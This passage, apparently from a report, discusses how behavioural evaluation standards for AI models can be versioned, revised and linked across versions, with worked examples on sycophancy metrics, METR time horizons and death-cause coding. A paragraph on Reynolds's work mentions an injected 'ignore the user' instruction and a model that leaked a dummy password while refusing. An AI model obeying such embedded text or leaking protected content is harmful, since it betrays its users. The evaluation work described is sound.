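| DeepSeek-R1-2505 | 0.64 | 85% |

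The judges also differed in which questions they flagged as ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 108 and was right about 52% of them, while o3 flagged 57 and was right about 91%.

Pei and colleagues plan to use one judge for all scores on a public leaderboard during a given period, and to replace it only if a new judge does better on all four of their measures of agreement with the experts. They will keep old scores under the old tag. This rule prevents an upgrade that improves one measure but worsens another, but it sets no minimum improvement, so a gain due to chance could be enough. Pei and colleagues also kept only the 585 queries on which two experts agreed, which makes the set easier than average in that respect. People who chose a judge for a behavioural standard this way would learn little about the borderline responses on which judges disagree most.

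The tags already appear in ROSE's published results. The replacement rule is less tested, since Pei and colleagues report no change of judge so far. A behavioural standard would need tags with more detail than a model and a month, because the wording of the judge's instructions matters too, and a company may update a model without changing its name.

Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, makes a more general case for separate versions. The paper studies how models handle text whose authority is unclear, such as a web page that contains the words "ignore the user". It versions the expected behaviour, the tested system, the scoring method and the categories separately, because each can be wrong while the others are right. A record of all the settings shows that two results come from different set-ups, but not which of these four things a change affected, so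 it doesn't identify what needs repair.

One of his test items illustrates the difference. It gives a model two conflicting instructions about colours and then tells it to follow "the previous instruction". Reynolds expected models to point out the ambiguity, but all three he tested named a colour, and not all the same one. He had recorded this as a lack of capability, but now thinks the expected answer may be wrong. He hasn't corrected it, because he would be changing the standard after seeing which models failed. He plans to have the item reassessed by people who haven't seen the models' answers. Maintainers of a behavioural standard should take the same precaution, since a developer whose model has just done badly has an obvious reason to propose a new definition.

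### A procedure for changing a definition

Bousetouane (2026), in *EIO-Agents*, sets out a formal procedure for such changes. EIO-Agents is an open specification for recording evaluations of AI agents. It defines 58 behaviours, such as acting on an instruction from an untrusted source, and lists the evidence that a tester must cite for each. Any change to the meaning of a behaviour, or to the rules for judging it, goes through five steps:

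1. The proposer names every affected identifier and describes the effect on evaluation records.
2. The public has at least 14 days to comment.
3. An implementation of the change follows, with regenerated "golden records", which are reference evaluations that the software must reproduce exactly.
4. The specification's maintainers approve the change.
5. They publish a new release.

The regenerated records are the most useful part to copy. A behavioural standard could keep a few hundred responses with agreed marks, and every proposal could list the marks it would change. Commenters could then argue about specific responses as well as the wording. But fourteen days would be a short comment period if they wanted to regrade their own data first.

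EIO-Agents also has separate version numbers for its software, its definitions and the format of its records. Each of its 41 definition files has a digest, a code computed from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. Every evaluation record includes these codes, so a reader can check exactly which definitions the testers used. But correcting a comma changes the code just as rewriting a definition does, so digests can't replace version numbers and a change log.

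EIO-Agents gives a behaviour a new version number when its meaning changes, so a reader needs both the name and the version to know what it means. Under Cimino's rule of concept permanence, the identifier alone is enough. Cimino's rule seems safer for published scores, because journalists and customers will often leave out the version number when they quote a result. Version numbers would still be useful for wording changes that aren't meant to alter what the definition covers.

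Nobody has shown yet that the procedure works in practice. Bousetouane's own company created and maintains EIO-Agents, the current release is still a "candidate", and he reports no change that has passed through the five steps. The testing so far concerns the software, such as whether its checker catches 31 errors that the developers deliberately insert into a valid record. The maintainers also plan to move all identifiers to a neutral naming system in one batch. Unless they publish a table that matches old identifiers to new ones, it will be hard to connect earlier records with later ones. A behavioural standard could avoid such a move by choosing neutral identifiers at the start.

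### Adding, splitting, merging and retiring categories

A change log can show that a category changed, but people who study trends also need to know where its cases went. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a framework that sorts professionals' exchanges with AI systems into categories, so that a bank or hospital can see where the advice tends to go wrong. Whenever a category changes, the record must show which earlier category its data belonged to.

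In his example, a bank has a category for AI recommendations justified by "credit risk data". Reviewers find that some of these recommendations cite regulatory guidance and others only the bank's internal assumptions, so they split the category in two and record the original as the parent of both. Analysts can then continue the old trend by adding up the cases in the two new categories.

The rule extends to the other kinds of change, as the table shows. The entries for adding and merging go beyond what Tempest-Walters describes.

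| Change | What maintainers record | What happens to the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Add | The date of the first measurement | It starts on that date, and earlier models count as "not measured" |
| Split | The old category as the parent of each new one | The total can continue, and the parts start at the split unless testers regrade old responses |
| Merge | All the old categories as parents of the new one | The separate trends end, and testers can calculate a combined one for earlier years from stored marks |
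| Retire | The date, the reason and where its cases now belong, if anywhere | It ends, and the old results stay on record |

A behaviour that wasn't measured must not be recorded as zero. EIO-Agents similarly prevents a behaviour that testers never assessed from appearing as a clean result. If two categories are merged, and 8% of responses contain one behaviour and 5% contain the other, the merged rate could be anything from 8% to 13%, depending on how many responses contain both. Testers can work out the merged rate only if they have kept the marks for each response.

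Tempest-Walters allows a change only if it improves the framework's ability to predict which AI outputs are out of line with policy or evidence by more than one standard error. This threshold is meant to stop reviewers from adding distinctions that reflect chance. A behavioural standard should also accept other reasons for change. For example, Yang and colleagues found that training had opposite effects on answer reversal and opinion mirroring, which would justify separate categories even if they didn't help to predict anything.

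Reynolds offers another good reason to split a category. One model in his study refused to reveal a dummy password but repeated the password while explaining its refusal. With a single category for "safe refusal", a judge would have to ignore either the refusal or the leak. Reynolds recommends recording different aspects of a response separately, such as what the model did and where the troublesome text came from. A revision to one aspect then leaves the others intact.

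Tempest-Walters proposes that reviewers retest the AI judge before new categories come into use. Its agreement with experts must be at least 0.61 on a weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less, and its marks must be stable when it repeats the work. This would complement the EIO-Agents procedure, since golden records can show that software applies a rule consistently but not that people and AI judges understand a new definition. So far, Tempest-Walters has tested only the scoring, on 57 treatment plans for 19 fictional patients, and has not put any category through the revision process.

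### Checking a split on 1,000 stored responses

The parent-category rule works only if the new categories together cover the same behaviour as the old one. Maintainers can check this by regrading stored responses. Suppose they have 1,000 responses from several models, and 120 of them count as sycophantic under version 1 of the standard. Version 2 replaces that category with two narrower ones, answer reversal and unwarranted praise. The table shows two possible results.

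| Responses marked as | Version 1 | Version 2, pure split | Version 2, wider definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reversal | – | 80 | 80 |
| Unwarranted praise | – | 55 | 85 |
| Both | – | 15 | 15 |
| At least one | 120 | 120 | 150 |

In the pure split, the counts for the two new categories add up to 135, but 15 responses belong to both, so the number of sycophantic responses is 80 + 55 − 15 = 120. The categories overlap because a single response can both abandon a correct answer and flatter the user. *Ten simple rules for making a vocabulary FAIR* recommends definitions that are unambiguous and ideally distinct, and these two definitions are still distinct.

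A split is pure only if the 120 responses are the same ones in both versions. If version 2 dropped ten of the original responses and added ten others, the total would still be 120, but what counts as sycophancy would have changed.

In the second case, version 2 marks the same 120 responses and 30 more, all for praise that version 1 allowed, so the definition has widened. If analysts followed the parent-category rule anyway, they would report a rise in sycophancy from 12% to 15%, although the responses have not changed.

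Reynolds's "taxonomy drift" measures this kind of change as the share of fixed prompt–response pairs whose category changes when maintainers revise the categories or instructions while claiming to keep the construct the same. It excludes changes that occur because a model gives a new response, since the behaviour itself has then changed. In the second case, 30 of the 1,000 responses move from "not sycophantic" to "sycophantic", so the drift is 3%, compared with zero in the pure split.

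These figures compare the versions at the level of the parent category. If the maintainers counted every response with a new label, even the pure split would show a drift of 12%, because all 120 sycophantic responses move to a narrower category. Reynolds's definition doesn't specify which level to use, so a standard would have to. A small drift can also be a large change for an uncommon behaviour. Here, a drift of 3% means that 25% more responses are labelled sycophantic.

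Some of the changes may come from the judge rather than the new definition. When Tempest-Walters had the same AI judge score his 57 treatment plans twice under identical conditions, its rating of how well a plan followed medical guidelines changed in nine cases (16%). His three-level scale leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no mark, but maintainers should still measure a baseline by having the judge apply the version 1 rubric a second time and counting how many marks change. Random changes would usually remove some responses as well as add others, so 30 additions and no removals would point to the new definition as the cause.

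A judge can also hide drift if it keeps applying its own definition of the behaviour. Reynolds cites work by Alloula and colleagues, who gave AI judges altered definitions of safety. The judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when the new definitions required changing more than 15%. If sycophancy judges respond as little to new definitions, the wider definition might actually cover far more than 30 extra responses. People should therefore regrade a sample by hand, without knowing which model wrote each response.

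Reynolds hasn't yet used the drift measure on a real revision. His pilot had only 18 test items and 54 responses, and he labelled all of them himself. But the calculation needs only stored responses and two sets of marks, so maintainers could try it on their first revision. If it showed that the definition had widened, they could either tighten the wording until it no longer covered the extra 30 responses, or accept the wider definition and give it a new identifier and name. In the second case, they would need to report both rates for a while, 12% under the old definition and 15% under the new one, so that others could begin linking the two sets of scores.

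## How can results be compared across versions?

In September 2026, the company Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index, an average of capability tests, twice within about a week. These revisions lowered the score of OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a score of 61 at the model's launch, and by 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 53.

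If every model had lost eight points, readers could simply have added them back. But Artificial Analysis published these scores for version 4.3 of the index:

| Model | Score at Astra's launch | Score on version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, Astra was level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On version 4.3, it was six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable. The tests had changed in between. For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a saturated science test, added two tests of office work, corrected some answer keys and gave more weight to tests with private items. Version 4.3 replaced two more tests, which make up 15% of the index. One was a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a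 computer's command line. Astra scored 59.1% on it and Sol scored 39.9%. Because this test counts for 10% of the index, that gap accounts for about 1.9 points of Astra's six-point lead over Sol.

The two versions measure different mixtures of skills, so neither is wrong. Astra is better than Sol at the new mixture. The same thing can happen with measures of behaviour, where customers will want to know whether a model flatters people less than the one it replaced.

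### Four remedies and what they assume

The easiest way to make results comparable is to re-score stored responses under the new rules, but this works only if the stored record contains everything the new rules cover. If version 2 of a sycophancy rubric also covers what an agent writes in a user's files, a record of the conversation alone won't be enough.

Rerunning old models on the new version gives the most direct comparison, but it requires that they are still available and work with the new harness. A very old model may not be able to use the tools that a current harness provides.

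A third approach keeps some items in both versions. If testers ran old models only on version 1 and new models only on version 2, they can use the shared items to measure how much the models differ, then use that difference to place the remaining items on one scale. The shared items must work the same way in both versions. If they leaked onto the web after version 1 was released, new models would do unusually well on them. Testers would then overestimate the models' progress and conclude that the new items were harder than they are.

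Finally, maintainers can publish scores on both versions for a period. This gives readers time to adjust and produces data for linking. The link stays accurate only if the relationship between the versions remains the same after the old one is retired, which is doubtful if later models behave in new ways.

Once a developer withdraws an old model, testers can no longer run it on the new version of a test or include it in an overlap period. They can still re-score its stored responses, or estimate its new score from models tested on both versions. Open-weight models are safer choices for these anchor models because testers can keep their own copies. But they may behave differently from the commercial models that most people use, so a standard would need anchors of both kinds. The standard should also require developers to give notice before withdrawing a model, so that testers have time to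 run the new version on it.

### A worked example of linking

Suppose a standard replaces its sycophancy metric, and testers run three anchor models on both versions. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Old metric | New metric |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor A | 10% | 16% |
| Anchor B | 20% | 28% |
| Anchor C | 30% | 40% |

Each extra 10 points on the old metric goes with 12 extra points on the new one, so the slope is 12/10 = 1.2. Anchor A's old score of 10 would give 12 at that slope, and its new score is 16, so there are 4 points to add:

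new = 4 + 1.2 × old

Now suppose a developer releases a model that takes only the new test and scores 34%. Testers can reverse the formula to estimate its score on the old one:

old = (34 − 4)/1.2 = 25

The new model therefore looks more sycophantic than anchor B and less sycophantic than anchor C. Comparing its 34% with anchor C's old score of 30% would have wrongly ranked the new model as the more sycophantic of the two.

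The conversion is reliable only within the anchors' range. A model with 2% on the new metric would get −1.7% on the old one, which is impossible. Converted scores also carry sampling error. If testers measured the 34% on 400 responses, its 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points, or 3.9 after conversion. That leaves out any error in the line itself, and real anchors would not fit a line so neatly.

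Testers then add a fourth model, D, which scores 20% on the old metric and 45% on the new one. Anchor B also scored 20% on the old metric but only 28% on the new one. No formula can convert an old score of 20% into both 28% and 45%. A formula for converting new scores to old ones would have to turn both 28% and 45% into 20%.

Testers might try to save the link by fitting the best line through all four models:

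new = 8.25 + 1.2 × old

This line is wrong for every model. It is 4.25 points too high for each of the three original anchors and 12.75 points too low for D. It also lowers the estimate for the model with 34% from 25% to about 21.5%, though nobody has learned anything new about that model.

The likely reason is that the new metric counts something the old one did not. For example, it may include agreement with delusions, which is common in D and rare in the anchors. Old scores contain no information about that behaviour, so no calculation can recover it. The maintainers should publish a break in the series. If the new test keeps the old items as a separate part, the maintainers can continue the old trend with that part alone.

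Astra and Sol are a real example of a failed link between versions, since both scored 61 on the old version but one scored 53 on the new version and the other 47. Testers can detect such a failure only if they have enough varied anchors. They cannot detect it with two, because a straight line fits any two points exactly. Three anchors from the same developer may also be too few if that developer trains all its models in a similar way.

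### Coding the same deaths twice

Government statisticians have dealt with breaks like this for decades. They count deaths by cause using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and a revision can make a disease suddenly seem to spread or recede. The United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) measured the effect in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, using 1,852,671 death records from 1996, about 80% of that year's total. They took records already classified under the ninth revision and classified them again under the tenth, which is the equivalent of re-scoring stored responses.

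For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

ratio = deaths under the new revision / deaths under the old revision

CDC's *Comparability ratio* gives a final ratio of 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia. For every 1,000 deaths attributed to influenza or pneumonia under the old rules, about 697 were attributed to them under the new rules. Pneumonia often follows another illness, and under the tenth revision coders choose that other illness as the underlying cause in more cases. Without the ratio, readers could have mistaken the rule change for a 30% fall in deaths. For Alzheimer disease the ratio is 1.5812, so the same change could have looked like a 58% rise.

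To compare death rates in 1998 and 1999, statisticians multiply the 1998 rate by the ratio and look at the remaining difference. The maintainers of a behavioural standard could do the same with a few thousand stored responses.

The published tables group thousands of codes into a short list of causes, and that list changed along with the classification. The old list put accidents and adverse effects of medical treatment in one category, while the new list separated them. If Anderson and colleagues had compared the two lists directly, the ratio for accidents would have mixed the effect of the new coding rules with the effect of the new grouping. They avoided this by applying the new grouping to both sets of codes. Maintainers who change a rubric and merge two categories in the same release would likewise need to apply the new categories to both sets of results.

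A category can change even when its ratio is near 1. The preliminary ratio for cancer was 1.0068 because many deaths moved into the category from pneumonia and nearly as many moved out, for example to HIV. Anyone studying particular cancers would still have had a problem.

The ratios also came out in stages. Computer programs rejected about a fifth of the 1996 records, and staff had coded only 13,703 of the rejected records by hand in time for the first report. The early ratios were close to the final ones for several major causes. Heart disease went from 0.9858 to 0.9852, and stroke and related diseases from 1.0588 to 1.0502. Maintainers could therefore publish a provisional link with a new version and refine it later, as long as they label it clearly.

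The precedent supports double-scoring more than it supports a universal conversion factor. The CDC warns that the ratios may not suit particular age, race or sex groups, because each group has its own mix of causes. In the same way, a new AI model's mix of sycophantic habits may differ from the mix in the stored responses, and then the average ratio will be wrong for it, as the line was for model D. The death records also had an advantage over stored responses, because a certificate describes the whole death under either revision, while a stored response shows only how a model reacted to the old items.

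### METR's change of tasks and harness

METR's time horizon has gone through both a planned revision and a correction. It measures capability rather than behaviour, but METR recorded the effects of both changes unusually well. *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the first version in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. About 102 tasks, or 45% of the new set, carried over unchanged. METR also moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops.

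Because the tasks and the harness changed together, METR ran further tests to separate their effects. It ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses, and three models on the new tasks with both. On the new tasks, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect, and those of the other two models changed by about a minute. Results varied more on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 with the new harness and o3's fell from 94 to 78, though both changes were well within the margins of error. However, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old harness. METR concluded that most of the overall change came from the tasks and from chance, and only a small part from the harness.

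The move had quite different effects on different models:

| Model | First version (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

When METR revised its tasks for version 1.1, time horizon estimates fell for weaker models and rose for stronger ones, so progress looked faster. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days on the first version and every 131 days on version 1.1. METR believes that the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend. It accepted this change to get a better set of tasks.

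METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, others would have needed a substantially different harness, and others were too weak when they came out to affect the trend. METR had run two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks with the old harness before OpenAI withdrew them. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it kept the old estimates and joined them to the new ones. This combined series gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, the same as in the first version. The match is weaker evidence that the two versions agree than it looks, because both calculations use the same figures for the three earliest models, which strongly influence such a long trend.

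*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated the release mainly as news about AI progress. It reported that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The new tasks did not produce this acceleration, because METR's table of both versions shows it on the first version too. On that version, time horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024, which is about tenfold growth a year. On version 1.1, they doubled every 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. The size of the speed-up therefore depends on the version used, which readers could not have worked out if METR had published only the new figures.

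### A correction without a new version number

About five weeks later METR corrected an error in its statistics. It estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the results:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

P is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person would need for it, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The software was supposed to find the h and β that best fitted the results, but it also penalised large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow.

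According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the penalty tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The correction on 3 March reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, often a factor of two in either direction. But the penalty would have made the growth between weak and strong models look somewhat faster than it was, whereas an error that affected all models equally would not have distorted comparisons between them.

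This kind of correction is the easiest to carry out, because METR could recalculate every model's score from the recorded passes and failures without running the model again. The labelling was weaker. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still uses the name Time Horizon 1.1 for the current series, and its update log includes an entry on the correction but doesn't give its size. Two people could therefore cite "Time Horizon 1.1" for the same model and give different numbers. Under the numbering scheme suggested earlier, a change that alters the scores of unchanged models would need a new major version.

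Copied scores make comparison across versions harder. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, and many articles and slides do the same less systematically. A correction reaches those copies only if someone updates them. If each published score included its version and calculation date, readers could at least recognise an old one.

### Scales that rest on shared models

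Epoch also produces its own Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even though few have been tested on all the same benchmarks. The method is similar to item response theory, but uses whole benchmarks in place of single items. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark from the available scores. Models tested on several benchmarks provide the links. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, test 2 connects them, so scores on tests 1 and 3 can be placed on the same scale. New benchmarks can be added and saturated ones can stop contributing without a break in the series. However, the estimates depend on one another, so adding a benchmark can slightly change an old model's score.

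The method relies on the benchmarks measuring largely the same thing. That is fairly plausible for capability, since models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding too. But in the tests by Yang and colleagues, even different sycophancy scores moved in opposite directions, so it is less plausible for behaviour. A single "good behaviour" index built this way would hide the differences that a standard should report. The method could still link successive tests of one narrow behaviour.

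AILuminate links results across versions through what Ghosh and colleagues call a reference system. The grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", depend partly on how a chatbot's rate of unsafe responses compares with the reference system's rate on the same prompts. Suppose the reference system responds unsafely to 4% of prompts and a chatbot to 2%. MLCommons then introduces harder prompts, and the rates rise to 6% and 3%. The chatbot's raw score is worse, but it still gives half as many unsafe responses as the reference system, so its grade can stay the same.

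The reference system thus serves as a permanent anchor model. The comparison is fair only if harder prompts affect the reference and the chatbot in the same proportion. New prompts that exploit a particular weakness of the reference would improve every other system's grade. Relative grades are also a poor measure of absolute risk, and they lose meaning if the reference becomes so outdated that every new chatbot easily beats it. MLCommons would then have to replace the reference and run the old and new ones side by side to keep the meaning of "Good" the same.

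### Trends that a revision leaves in doubt

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how hard it is to interpret a trend after several changes. It scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, such as training data and computing power, so it measures companies' conduct, not model behaviour. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, and conclude that earlier progress has deteriorated.

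The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same indicators, but the 21-point rise between them is hard to interpret because the researchers changed how they collected information. In 2023 they searched for what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which contained new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this. The rise reflects real disclosures, though companies made them partly because the researchers asked.

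For 2025 the researchers significantly changed the indicators, adding questions on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not prepare a report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. The 17-point fall could therefore reflect less openness, harder questions, a different group of companies or less cooperation from them.

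Some of these explanations can be checked. The new companies can't account for the whole fall, because six companies that took part in both years also lost points, from 2 at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. Those scores still come from two different sets of indicators, so better evidence comes from individual facts that the researchers asked about in both years. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, which a change of scale can't explain. The researchers could extend this check by scoring the companies' 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators, or by publishing a separate average for the questions that stayed the same.

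OpenAI had already warned about comparing old and new behaviour scores before the Astra card. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company measures ChatGPT's replies to people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company defines good and bad replies in detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. Because these tools evolve, OpenAI writes, "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones".

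OpenAI ran an updated GPT-5 and the previous GPT-5 on the same test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, which makes the comparison sound in that respect. The updated model gave acceptable replies in 92% of the conversations, and the previous one did so in 27%. If OpenAI then made its taxonomy stricter and a later model scored 88%, readers couldn't tell whether the model had become worse unless OpenAI also graded the older replies by the new taxonomy.

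Estimates of rare behaviour are even more sensitive to changes in measurement. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a revised detector wrongly flagged a further 0.03% of users, the estimate would rise to 0.10%, an increase of over 40%, even though the users had not changed. OpenAI's warning is honest, but readers must still work out which measurements have changed and by how much. A standard could require developers to publish the previous model's score under both the old and new rules whenever they revise a metric.

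### The case for leaving some metrics frozen

Maintainers would need less linking if they left some metrics unchanged. Artificial Analysis says it held back updates to keep its index stable through several major model launches, and it released version 4.2 only when the index was in danger of becoming irrelevant. By then, models had saturated one of its tests. The delay made the launches easier to compare, but the index became less informative about the best models.

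Freezing a metric keeps the trend unbroken, prevents anyone from adjusting the metric after seeing an embarrassing result, and provides a check on revised metrics. If a new sycophancy test shows a large improvement and the frozen one shows none, testers know to look for the cause before announcing progress.

To compare results across versions, testers would have to freeze the harness, the rubric and the judge as well as the questions. The 2024 edition of the Transparency Index showed that freezing the questions alone is not enough. An open-weight judge would be the safest choice because no company can withdraw or update it. But an old judge may misread newer models' responses, so people should still mark a sample from each new model by hand.

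The items would also have to stay private for years, because scores on published items can be hard to interpret. When METR left out the 15% of its tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at a few of them, but outsiders have no way to confirm this.

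Someone must also keep running the frozen test on new models. METR still publishes its first series of time horizons, but that series stops with models from November 2025. Readers can use it to check old claims, but not to assess newer models.

The strongest objection to freezing a metric is that it preserves mistakes, such as faulty test items. A definition of sycophancy written in 2026 may also leave out whatever worries people most in 2030. If journalists quote the frozen score, developers will have a reason to keep improving it after it has stopped mattering. These are good reasons not to freeze a whole standard, and not to freeze its first version before outsiders have had time to find the faults.

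The reasons against freezing a whole test set are weaker for a small part of it. A frozen set of 500 private items would be enough to detect a large change. If a model's sycophancy rate fell from 12% to 6%, the difference would be more than three times its standard error. A fall from 12% to 10% would be about as large as its standard error, so the set couldn't confirm it. The frozen items would best cover narrow behaviours with stable definitions, such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects without a reason. Unwarranted praise is less suitable because researchers still disagree about where it begins.

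Developers could report the score on the frozen test set beside the current score, under a separate name to avoid confusion. The maintainers should end the series when nearly every model reaches the maximum score or the test items leak. They can link the old series to a new one if they have already started a second frozen set and run several models on both.

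## Who should decide what changes?

Someone has to approve each of these changes, from dropping a faulty item to ending a frozen series. Suppose a developer proposes that a polite opening such as "What a thoughtful plan!" should no longer count as sycophancy if sound criticism follows. The proposal may well be right, but it would also improve the developer's score. The review body needs to know enough to judge the proposal and be independent enough for outsiders to trust its decision.

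### Five designs for a review body

MLCommons and the committees of ISO/IEC already exist. The other three designs in the table are proposals.

| Design | Who takes part | Who pays | Who can propose a change | Who approves it | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce attached to a regulator (proposal) | Vetted independent experts | Not specified | Members, with advice from outsiders | The taskforce | Every 12 months, or sooner after a formal alert |
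| Audit standards board (proposal) | Developers, auditors, regulators and the public | Left open | Left open | Left open | As new questions arise |
| MLCommons (exists) | Industry, academia, government and civil society | Not stated in its plan | Qualified contributors, for prompts | Not stated in its plan | When statistics show that prompts have declined |
| ISO/IEC committees (exist) | Experts from national standards bodies and business groups | Participants contribute experts' time | Members, through a formal process | Members, by consensus | When members agree |
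| Open public challenge (proposal) | Anyone | Left open | Anyone | Nobody in particular | At once |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose systemic risks. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been formally peer reviewed, proposes a taskforce to set the standards for those evaluations. The taskforce would also help to maintain a list of the risks, approve outside evaluators and audit their results. It could sit within the Act's Scientific Panel, whose members must be independent of industry, or its Advisory Forum, which can include industry experts.

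The taskforce's main advantage is its link to a regulator, which would give developers a strong reason to follow its standards, because a bad evaluation result could lead the regulator to demand safety measures or remove a model from the market. Its main weakness is that it may be slow. Paskov and colleagues warn that conflict-of-interest rules and the need for consensus could delay its work, and developers may release several models between its yearly updates. It could act sooner after a "qualified alert", the AI Act's term for a formal warning about a systemic risk, but a sycophancy test that was slowly losing its value would probably not justify one.

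*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent board that would keep the rules for AI audits up to date. The paper compares it to the Financial Accounting Standards Board in the United States, which issues guidance when companies face new accounting questions. A similar board for AI behaviour could rule on whether "What a thoughtful plan!" counts as sycophancy, and every evaluator could then apply the same ruling. This would be faster than rewriting the whole standard. But a ruling that changed the marks of existing responses would have the same effect as a new rubric, so it should also get a new version number.

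Manheim and colleagues leave the board's structure, funding and governance to a coalition of developers, auditors and public bodies. This is a weakness because these choices would largely determine how independent the board was. If developers paid for it and held most of the seats, it could become the kind of industry-led body that the paper criticises.

MLCommons has the advantage of experience, since it already runs AILuminate and has testing agreements with AI providers. Under its plan for renewing prompts, contributors would earn more trust as they qualified, much as volunteers do on Wikipedia. The plan covers who may write prompts in some detail, but not who votes on changes to the hazard categories or who pays for the work. MLCommons is a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, the US tax category for business associations, and its community includes the industry whose products it tests. Using statistics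 to select prompts for retirement leaves less room for lobbying, though people still have to choose the thresholds.

Formal standards committees could spread a definition more widely than any other design in the table. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022) defines basic AI terms. Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, adopted it without changes, and the national standards bodies of 34 countries then had to implement it. But its first edition appeared in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, which shows how quickly new products can make a formal text outdated. These committees have also done little work on measurement, according to a US government plan quoted in Lane's *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026). They would suit a stable vocabulary better than a set of prompts that needs replacing every few months.

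Under open public challenge, anyone could inspect the evaluation data, point out a behaviour that the metrics miss, or publish an improved version of a test. A clinician might notice that a model romanticises a user's distress, even though no rubric mentions it. Open challenge brings in people whom a committee would not have thought to invite. But if critics produce three rival versions of a sycophancy test, someone still has to choose which one developers must report. Open evaluation data is also more likely to contaminate models' training data. Open challenge is therefore a good way to find faults, but it can't replace a review body.

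A standard could combine these designs, because its decisions differ in difficulty and urgency. Maintainers could replace a leaked prompt under rules agreed in advance, without a vote. A change to a rubric or a construct could alter every developer's score, so it should go to an independent review body after public comment. Once a definition has been stable for several years, maintainers could submit it to ISO/IEC.

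### How one group handled its comments

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* is a glossary whose revision is well documented. Its first edition defined 65 terms. The public could comment through an online form for four weeks in October and November 2023, and the European Commission told contributors in advance that it would publish their comments.

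The group received 34 contributions, which concerned 41 of the 65 terms. Six named experts handled them as follows:

1. They removed comments that were off topic or concerned terms that the first edition had listed as pending.
2. They checked the rest against two published criteria: whether a suggestion helped readers understand a risk-based approach to AI, and whether it advanced cooperation between the EU and the US. They gave special attention to suggestions with authoritative references, and looked for references themselves where contributors had given none.
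3. They set aside the suggestions for 14 terms because these did not meet the criteria, and considered amending the other 27.
4. They amended 24 terms and added 13 new ones.

The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's terminology left out terms that the EU or US was still defining in law, so as "not to interfere with these". At least some of the terms added in the second edition had been left out for this reason. The second edition takes its definition of a deep fake from the AI Act. A behavioural standard might also need to wait before defining terms that a pending law is about to define.

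The second edition came out fairly quickly, in April 2024, less than five months after comments closed. Readers can see the comments, the criteria and a list of the amended terms. But the document doesn't explain each of the 14 rejections or show the old definitions beside the new ones. The experts also treated the lack of comments on 24 terms as evidence of an emerging consensus, but with only 34 contributions, it may just mean that few people had time to read the whole list.

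The process was also easier than revising a behavioural metric would be. Few of the terms describe how models behave, although one addition is "confabulation", meaning false answers that sound plausible. No published score depended on the wording, so companies had less to gain from changing it.

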